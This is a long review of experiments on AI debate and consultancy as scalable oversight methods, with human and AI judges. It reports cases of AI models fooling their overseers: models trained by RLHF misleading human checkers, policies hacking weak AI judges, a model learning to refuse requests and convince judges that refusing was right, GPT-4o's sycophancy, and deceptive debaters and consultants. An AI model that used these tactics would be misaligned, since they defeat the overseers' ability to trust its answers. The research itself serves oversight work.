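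Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. How much finding nothing should reassure them depends on how likely their research was to expose an error. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right and a search finds nothing against it. The chance that it is right rises to 94% if the search would expose 80% of errors, but only to 77% if it would expose 10%.

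A debate gives the job of finding errors to an opponent who should be better at it than the judge. Recchia and colleagues tried a very simple version in a preliminary experiment, where 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 about each question. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for GPT-3.5 alone. The experiment did not include debates with several rounds, so it provides little evidence about whether rebuttals would help. It does suggest that when judges already have a fairly reliable model, a debate needs to do better than simply trusting that model, which is a harder baseline than an adviser who is wrong half the time.

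### Debates about unfamiliar science

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues published experiments with 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technological topics, including black-hole images, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. The judges were not experts. Before each debate, they chose between a true and a false general belief about the topic, and the researchers kept the number choosing each belief roughly equal. The judges then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them, and chose again.

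In one debate, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both for the true claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and for the false claim that it had only funded exploratory research. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had carried passengers. The dishonest one answered that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges were told not to look anything up, and no software certified the debaters' evidence.

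Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered its question, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%, while debate raised it from 58% to 68%.

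The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but someone flipping a coin for each of the 92 answers would match or beat its final accuracy about 9% of the time. People who had started with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the wrong statement. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

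These judges did much worse than those in Michael and colleagues' debates, who reached 84% accuracy. One likely reason is that debaters could make up facts about the world, and these judges had no genuine quotations to check them against. These debates were also shorter, and many of the judges started with a relevant false belief, so the experiments cannot show how much of the gap is due to the lack of quotations.

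#### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether combining judges' verdicts would improve accuracy. After the experiments, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. Majority votes were correct in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% after them. When votes were weighted in proportion to each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debates, the weighted votes were correct in only two more groups than the majority votes.

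If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority will be right 65% of the time, so voting should give a small gain. Voting worked much less well when judges shared a mistake, as the theory of diverse juries predicts. With confidence-weighted voting, accuracy was 86% in groups where most members began with a true general belief and 44% in groups where most began with a false one.

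Discussing the question in groups did not improve accuracy either. In a separate condition, groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

The results with AI judges were mixed. When the researchers gave the models no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though this drop was not statistically significant, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain.

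The researchers also created panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and instructed some copies to hold a true general belief and the others a false one. In three-judge panels, a lone judge with the correct answer abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the correct one 17.7% of the time. In seven-judge panels, the figures for minority judges were 16.5% and 8.6%. Correct minorities switched more often even though they had reported slightly more confidence. The difference in switching was not significant in an analysis that controlled for confidence.

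In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave way more often when they were wrong than when they were right. With seven judges, 27.8% of incorrect minority judges adopted the correct answer, while 11.1% of correct minority judges abandoned it. This reversal was statistically clear in seven-judge panels but not in three-judge ones. Because the panels varied both models and personas, the experiment cannot show which made the difference.

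### Anchoring, fallacies, jargon and verbosity

An argument can persuade by its style as well as its content. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes an October 2026 experiment in which 369 people each judged one of 68 AI-written debates about detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could interpret the story's facts freely but could not invent any.

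Four of the debates were ordinary ones. In the other 64, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four devices:

- Anchoring, which means building later arguments around facts that the judge heard at the start.
- Fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's case.
- Jargon, in the form of legal or forensic language that adds no substance.
- Verbosity, or more words and supporting detail than the argument needs.

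Each device was assigned to the honest side as often as to the dishonest one. Overall, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant because only about 75 people judged debates with each device.

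The researchers had also screened the debates on six AI models, keeping a rewritten debate only if the device moved at least one model's verdict towards the side using it and moved none away. The 8.6-point figure therefore applies to devices selected for their effect on AI judges, and a typical long-winded or jargon-filled argument might have less influence on people.

Whether using a device beats using none is also less clear. People sided with the first speaker 70.8% of the time when neither side used a device, 66.9% when the first speaker used one and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The 8.6-point figure is half the difference between the last two percentages. Compared with using none, using a device seems to have helped only the second speaker. But only 72 people judged debates without devices, so that comparison is imprecise.

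Another limitation is that the researchers rewrote one side's arguments but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the new fallacy or pointed out that the jargon was empty. Debate relies on the opponent to expose such devices, so the experiment may make them look harder to resist than they would be in a real debate.

Most judges did not notice the devices. Among those who judged a rewritten debate, 30% correctly identified the side using the device and 11% identified the device itself. Nearly half of the people who read an ordinary debate also reported bias. People who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit, and familiarity with a device did not protect people from it.

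Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four stories used the same speaking order in all its debates, so the gap could come from an advantage to speaking first or from the honest side having stronger cases in the two stories where it went first.

### Features that a liar can copy

Jargon and verbosity come closest to the signals a judge should ignore under Spence's model, because an AI model can add legal terms or extra detail to a false accusation as easily as to a true one. Anchoring is similar if both sides have favourable facts to open with. In the detective experiment, the devices were equally common on both sides, so they carried no information about who was guilty, but they still influenced verdicts.

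The harm a persuasive device does depends on which debaters use it. Suppose judges would otherwise be right 60% of the time, and the device raises a debater's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points. If only dishonest debaters use it, accuracy falls to about 51%. If both sides use it and the effects cancel out, accuracy stays at 60% and the judge has more to read. Training would probably teach the device to both sides, since it helps each of them win. The result would be a pooling equilibrium, in which the judge can't use the device to tell honest debaters from dishonest ones.

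Fallacies could be different, because an opponent can point out the faulty step in the reasoning, and a liar with no sound argument may need fallacies more than an honest debater does.

A debater's general approach is not much more informative. Rahman and colleagues used two AI models to classify the strategies in their debates and consultancies. With sceptical judges, both models detected the conflicting-evidence strategy in 52% of sessions where the consultant was right and 43% where it was wrong. A judge who started at 50% and saw this strategy should therefore become only about 55% confident that the consultant was right. Appeals to critical thinking were slightly more common when the consultant was wrong (20% compared with 15%). Training could easily remove differences this small.

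Quotations are harder to fake, but an argument that contains many of them is not necessarily honest. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants quoted more text per round than the two debaters combined. Even so, dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

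A claim that withstands a well-informed opponent is the hardest thing for a liar to imitate. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why debaters could persuade judges with less quoted evidence than consultants needed.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. Requiring a second round would prevent these early endings, but using evidence well depends on the debaters' skill.

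Lying can also be a disadvantage until a model learns to do it well. In the same study, GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. Judges were no more accurate with GPT-4 debate (78%) than with GPT-4 consultancy (80%). The human consultants lied much better, and a model trained to persuade judges could learn to do the same.

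Payments can also favour deceptive arguments. Parrish and colleagues gave the writers of counter-arguments a larger bonus for winning with the wrong answer, because they expected that to be harder. This was a sensible way to get strong false arguments for an experiment, but in a system meant to reward honesty, it would make a successful lie more rewarding and could offset any extra effort it took.

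Judges may do better by looking for evidence that fits one account and not the other. In one of the detective stories, someone steals a diamond necklace from a bedroom with a plush carpet. The culprit wore pointed heels, which leave marks in carpet, while the innocent suspect had pockets large enough to hide a necklace. Judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence such as the heel marks were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for those who gave other reasons. But in another story, judges who cited physical evidence were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Telling judges to favour physical evidence would therefore not be enough, because a liar can cite physical evidence just as easily, such as the innocent suspect's large pockets.

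## Debate experiments with AI judges and untrained debaters

Experiments with AI judges are cheap enough to run on thousands of questions, and the experimenter can choose how capable the judge is and which facts it is given. Many of these experiments use released models as debaters without further training, so nobody has optimised the arguments to exploit the judge's errors.

### Debate compared with the judge's own answer

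In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of two-choice questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated against itself, and the four judge models ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. On some tasks the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. On others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

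Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. It did less well when compared with a judge answering the question alone. When an article was hidden from the judge, all the judges except Gemma 7B were more accurate after a debate than without one, but every judge did best when it could read the article. When nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro had no significant gain, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate on their own. Much of debate's benefit therefore came from giving the judge facts it lacked.

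Kenton and colleagues also looked at the cases where a model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. In consultancy, judges accepted the model's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the model, judges rejected wrong answers much more often but accepted right ones slightly less often.

These two effects can cancel out in the judge's accuracy but still affect training. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that accepts every answer is right 84 times and rewards 16 wrong answers. A judge that accepts 75 of the right answers and rejects 9 of the wrong ones is also right 84 times, but rewards only 7 wrong answers.

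More capable judges generally did better. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports the same pattern on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to test truthfulness. Carro and colleagues found that weaker AI judges, unlike human judges, did not correct their judgments through debate. In *Scaling Laws*, the debaters' performance stayed flat as they became more capable, which the paper describes as promising. But one debater's win is the other's loss, so the flat result doesn't rule out an advantage for stronger liars.

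### When a critic helps the judge

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate was no better than consultancy when GPT-5-mini argued and GPT-5-nano judged, or when Qwen3-8B argued and Qwen3-4B judged. The results changed with more capable models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge from the same family on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

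In their format, a proposer writes a solution and a critic (the same model) either agrees or disagrees with it. The two then exchange arguments for two rounds, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem, and neither debater has to argue against its own assessment of the answer. In consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

They scored judges by macro-F1, so a judge could not do well by accepting every solution. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of this F1 and the equivalent F1 for rejecting wrong solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 82% for correct solutions and 0% for wrong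 ones, so its macro-F1 is 41%.

In June they added three pairings on mathematics in a rewritten post. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage for all eight pairings, broken down by what the judge saw.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
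| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain for the larger Qwen pairing from 14 points to 7. In the three pairings that gained, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than under consultancy, and rejected about as many correct ones. The critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails. In a separate test on code, replacing the critic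 with a second consultant did not produce the same gain.

#### The proposed condition

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by saying that two things must both be true for debate to help:

- The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution.
- The judge must check the critic's claims rather than repeat them.

The critic had no such advantage in the two pairings where debate failed. It was slightly worse than the judge for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points better for the smaller Qwen models. Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so this does not explain why debate worked in some and failed in others.

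The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict to see whether it had checked claims itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the full debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the transcripts reviewed for consultancy and 31% for debate, while Qwen3-4B did so in 67% for consultancy and 53% for debate. With a critic present, these two judges often summarised the disagreement instead of investigating it.

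In every pairing, the two requirements were either both met or both unmet, so the experiment cannot show whether both are necessary. A later post by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, also casts doubt on the second requirement. It reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge did its own checking in 98% of the reviewed debates, yet its recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which could explain part of the drop, but the post concludes that judges are probably just rubber-stamping the critic.

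If the judge adopts the critic's verdict, the honesty of the result depends on the critic's honesty. Critics in these experiments had little incentive to mislead, since they chose which side to take and no training reward depended on the verdict. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the setup was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The results show that a capable and mostly honest second opinion can help a weaker judge, but the experiments don't test whether honest arguments win against deceptive ones.

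The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject equally often. If half of all solutions are correct, a judge guessing at random has a macro-F1 of 50% when it accepts half of them, but about 40% when it accepts nine in ten. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures, which show that the metric doesn't explain the main result. Debate raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points in the three successful code and logic pairings, and by about 1 point in the others, which was not significant.

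The choice of baseline matters more in mathematics. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6 points, but the judge did as well when it saw only the solution as it did with debate. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only corrected for this. But in the three successful code and logic pairings, debate beat showing the solution alone by 15 to 19 points.

#### Rebuttals and extra computation

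Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting their debates from three turns to one.

This fits poorly with the theory, in which a longer exchange narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it. Programming problems may not need that process, because a single failing input can prove a program is wrong. A false argument with a hundred steps would be a better test. Most experimental debates are also free-form, so debaters don't have to divide a claim into parts that an opponent can attack. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

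Some of the benefit of debate may also come from the extra computation. *VeRA* (2026) compared a debate system with a single GPT-5.2 judge on 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. The single judge accepted an average of 24.7 of the 137 wrong answers and rejected 27.7 of the 58 right ones. With debate, these figures fell to 3.0 and 21.0. But debate used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, and the comparison doesn't show how well a single judge would do with the same number of calls.

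### Fact checks that helped the dishonest side

An experiment in April 2026 found that letting a judge check a few facts could make the judge easier to deceive. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents and prepared 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economic position. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds.

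The judge was either another copy of the 70B model or an 8B model. It saw the debate but not the description. It could ask a separate fact-checking model whether the description supported an assertion, and the checker was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Fact checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
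| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure covers 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which covers 39. If the dishonest side's true win rate were 1.9%, it would lose all 39 debates about 47% of the time, so the result for 20 checks doesn't show that many checks are better than none.

The experimenter read the debates in which checks had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and found two main causes. One was that the checker called a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater false, which happened in about 60% of these cases with the 70B judge. In one debate, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but not whether there had been a dispute. The checker should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which undermined the honest debater's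 case.

A judge should not abandon a well-supported view because the checker returns one "no". Suppose the judge assigns a 98% probability to a debater being honest, and the checker returns "no" for 10% of honest debaters' statements and 60% of dishonest debaters' statements. After a single "no", the judge should still assign an 89% probability to the debater being honest.

The other cause, paltering aided by the fact-checker, accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the checker confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the debater's whole case was stronger. Either side could make true statements that don't bear on the answer, so confirming one doesn't help the judge decide who is right.

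The experimenter regards the checker's errors as more a flaw in the experiment's design than a deep problem with debate, and expects irrelevant facts to mislead more capable judges less often. But people also misread fact checks and trust speakers for saying things that are true but irrelevant. Recursive protocols may offer a remedy, because they let the opponent choose which claim the judge checks, and an honest opponent would have no reason to choose an irrelevant one. The experiment didn't test this because it let the judge choose.

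The 70B judge's success without any checks is also surprising, because the judge knew nothing about the fictional worlds. The debaters may have been too weak to argue convincingly for false answers.

### Does lying cost a model anything?

Kenton and colleagues gave debaters Elo scores, which estimate a player's strength from wins and losses, to see whether false arguments win less often than true ones. Every debater did better when it argued for the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became stronger. Part of the models' earlier training was meant to make them honest, and this may have made them worse at arguing for false answers.

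A debater assigned a false answer may still believe it. To study belief separately from truth, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used moral dilemmas and questions of opinion in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models the same 300 questions several times and in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then argued for and against their own views, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

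All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, in both consultancy and debate. Carro and colleagues think this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge's own opinions could also explain the result. When different models debated the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. AI models often share opinions, so a model arguing for its own view may also have been arguing for the judge's. A better test would have two models defend the same answer when only one of them believes it.

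Carro and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to compare single arguments written by the same model for and against its own view. GPT-5 rated the insincere arguments, those against the model's view, as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may lead to more elaborate accounts, as it does with people, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI. Models may also use more evidence when defending the harder side. Either way, a system that rewards arguments for their apparent quality could favour insincere ones, even if sincere ones win more debates.

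Letting debaters choose their side did not make them stick to their beliefs. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with the model's own and asked which side the model wanted to defend. The models switched to the judge's supposed side much more often than when no judge was described. The actual judge was not told to hold those values, so switching may not have helped them win. But the switching shows that letting debaters choose sides favours the truth only if they expect the judge to accept it.

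### Debaters who may change their minds

A different approach is to let the two sides try to agree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 difficult questions, selected so that two AI models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model had to keep defending its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the verdict.

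Judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate. They were right 57.0% of the time when the two models wrote separate arguments without responding to each other, so on average the exchange in debate made judges less accurate. The better model in each pair initially answered about 65% of these questions correctly. Always trusting that model would have beaten every method, although a real judge might not know which model is better.

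Collaboration's advantage over debate also depended on the judge being weak. With one pair of models, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from the conflict between debaters.

The judge has little influence over the outcome of a collaborative discussion. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, accepted their joint answer at least 99.5% of the time. The models sometimes agreed on the wrong answer, even though one of them had started with the right one.

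Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, so their results don't show that collaboration would make dishonest models honest. If judges kept accepting nearly every joint answer, two models that both gained from a false answer could agree on it.

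## Experiments that optimise arguments against a judge

An untrained debater's false arguments may lose only because the debater has not learned to make them convincing. Researchers can train a model on a judge's verdicts, or approximate that training with best-of-*n* selection, and then measure whether the winning answers become more accurate or only more convincing.

### One sender and no opponent

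Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on approval, usually involves one sender and no opponent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model with ordinary reward signals rather than ones designed to be exploited, and asked people to check its answers from before and after training. The rate at which people mistook wrong answers for right ones rose by 24% on questions about long stories and by 18% on programming problems.

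In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened another reward that kept this behaviour in check. The company's tests had looked good and users in a trial had seemed to like the model, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear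 how much the ratings alone contributed.

When an AI judges questions with known answers, researchers can compare every verdict with the truth. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems. The reward depended on how likely a fixed AI judge was to call the final answer correct, and the judge saw the solution but not the right answer. The table shows the results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) over 150 training steps against three judges from the same family.

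| Judge's size | Model's accuracy | Share of its answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

The smallest judge ended up accepting almost everything, so its approval no longer carried any information. The wrong answers it accepted were fairly ordinary mistakes. In one solution that even the largest judge accepted, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

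When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead of a judge's approval, its accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. None of the judges produced a detectable gain. The smaller model didn't detectably improve when rewarded for correct answers either, so its lack of progress may not be due to the judges. However, it got much worse only when it trained against the weaker judges. Better judges were harder to fool, but with only 12 pairings, Wang could not determine whether this depended on the judge's own ability or on the gap between judge and model.

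In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a model can also learn to fool judges stronger than the one it trained against. They had a strong model grade many responses and taught smaller judges to imitate its grades. Only some of these judges reasoned before grading. Models trained against the judges that did not reason soon earned nearly full marks from them, but their marks from the strong model fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges earned high marks from the strong model too.

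When the researchers read the outputs behind this apparent success, they found that the model they inspected had learned to decline requests and add text that convinced judges that declining was the right response. GPT-4.1, which was not used in its training, preferred the model's creative writing to a standard competitor's about 90% of the time. Rewriting the strong judge's instructions to warn against this tactic didn't help.

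The two kinds of judge had agreed with the strong model about equally well on a fixed set of responses, so this agreement did not predict how they would perform against a model trained to get their approval.

Arguing for the truth gives a persuader with no opponent some advantage, but it may not be large. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that being right made AI models more persuasive, but by less than it did for humans. When people were unsure, the models argued for true and false claims equally well. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident in the truth. Nobody had optimised these models against a judge. The study suggests that truth's advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive.

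### Debaters selected or trained to win

In a debate, the advantage of being right can grow as debaters become more persuasive. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of hidden-story questions as Michael and colleagues, but with AI debaters. Best-of-*n* selection made the debaters more persuasive, with another model predicting which of the *n* candidate arguments the judge would like. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer when the senders' arguments were selected this way from 16 candidates.

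| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Across 20 debaters, those with higher overall win rates had a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer. Judges were therefore more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, including AI judges whose preferences had not guided the selection. In consultancy the effect reversed, because selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than it helped those arguing for the right one.

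As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could not pass off invented quotations as real. Each debater was also limited to 150 words per turn, because AI judges tended to favour longer arguments.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters instead of only selecting their arguments. At each turn, their model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from each to a verdict. Training then made the speech that did better with the judge more probable. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although nothing in the training rewarded accuracy. Training consultants in a similar way didn't make the judge more accurate.

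Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Trained consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters' success carried over to a different judge much better than the consultants' did. Arnesen and colleagues note that if an easy tactic such as repetition works equally well for true and false claims, learning it should not make the judge more accurate. This applies Spence's condition to style. Debate may help because repetition impresses a judge less when an opponent presents better evidence.

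They also varied how the judge heard the two sides, to find out where the benefit of debate came from.

| What the judge heard | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants, judged separately and then compared | 72% |
| Two opposed consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Two debaters who could answer each other | 77% |

Most of the gain came from hearing both sides. The remaining two points could be due to rebuttals or to training against an opponent, which only the debaters had. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, where nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. The experiment therefore supports training with an opponent, but gives little support to the idea that debate works because lies are easy to refute.

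### Proposals selected by the verdict

The debaters in these experiments had to defend assigned answers. In practice, developers would want a model to propose its own answers, and might use debate only to train it. The accuracy of its answers would then matter more than the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, and one could change without the other.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tested debate on 28 difficult questions about programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model scored the results. The researchers could then calculate which solutions would win under different amounts of selection by the proposer and the critic.

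Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone increased their win rate but made them less accurate on programming and Lean. On the visual puzzles, it made solutions about 20 percentage points more accurate, so optimising against a weak judge does not always favour errors. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy on programming and Lean. Adding the proposer's replies improved accuracy further on programming and the puzzles but reduced it on Lean.

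Part of this could have come from the extra text, so the researchers also tested the proposer with more room to think and no critic. Debate still did better than extra thinking on programming and the puzzles, but worse on Lean.

Using the strongest of ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference to accuracy. Arcadia Alignment considers this result inconclusive, because the estimates became noisier with more selection and the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique generally added little.

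In one published example of a weaker and a stronger critique, the problem was to find how many random moves a token needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree, and the proposed program used a wrong formula. If the token starts in the middle of three points in a row, the formula gives 6. The weaker critique also put the value at 6, in agreement with the formula, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The stronger critique put the correct value at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

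The correct value is 5, because the token takes one move to reach an end and then an average of four more to reach the other. The stronger critique used an input on which the formula does fail, but it gave the wrong value for the correct answer. The critic's overall position and the judge's verdict were both correct, but the judge had accepted a false statement that was decisive.

#### Limiting how hard the sender optimises

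An experiment in August 2026 tested a different remedy, limiting the optimisation itself. It resembled the game in which players reveal pixels of a handwritten digit, but divided each image into 36 squares and let the judge see four. To limit optimisation, it used a quantiliser, which ranks the available moves by how well they would score and picks at random from the top share instead of always taking the best. Widening that share weakens the optimisation.

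Against a judge trained on randomly chosen squares, the strongest consultant named the true class of the image 3 to 23 percentage points less often than a consultant that used random squares. Full optimisation did much less harm when there was an opponent, and the result stayed within 4 points of the random baseline. But debate never beat that baseline by more than 3 points, even with the best amount of optimisation. The opponent mostly kept the sender from exploiting the judge's errors, and selecting squares at random did this almost as well.

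Debate's advantage over consultancy also largely disappeared when the judge trained on the evidence that the senders chose. On handwritten digits, a judge that could see the claimed label was right 94.4% of the time with a consultant and 94.1% with the best form of debate. But training a judge this way requires the true labels, and developers most need oversight methods when they don't have those labels. Random evidence is also unusually informative about an image, whereas four random sentences from a book would rarely settle a question about its plot.

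### Training a proposer and a critic together

Reinforcement learning is a harder test than selection because it can gradually produce arguments that the original model would almost never have written, while selection is limited to arguments the model already writes occasionally.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. The model acted as both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. Six favourable votes gave the proposer a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A penalty discouraged critiques longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

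Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The 2-point gain is modest, but avoiding the later fall may be more useful, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

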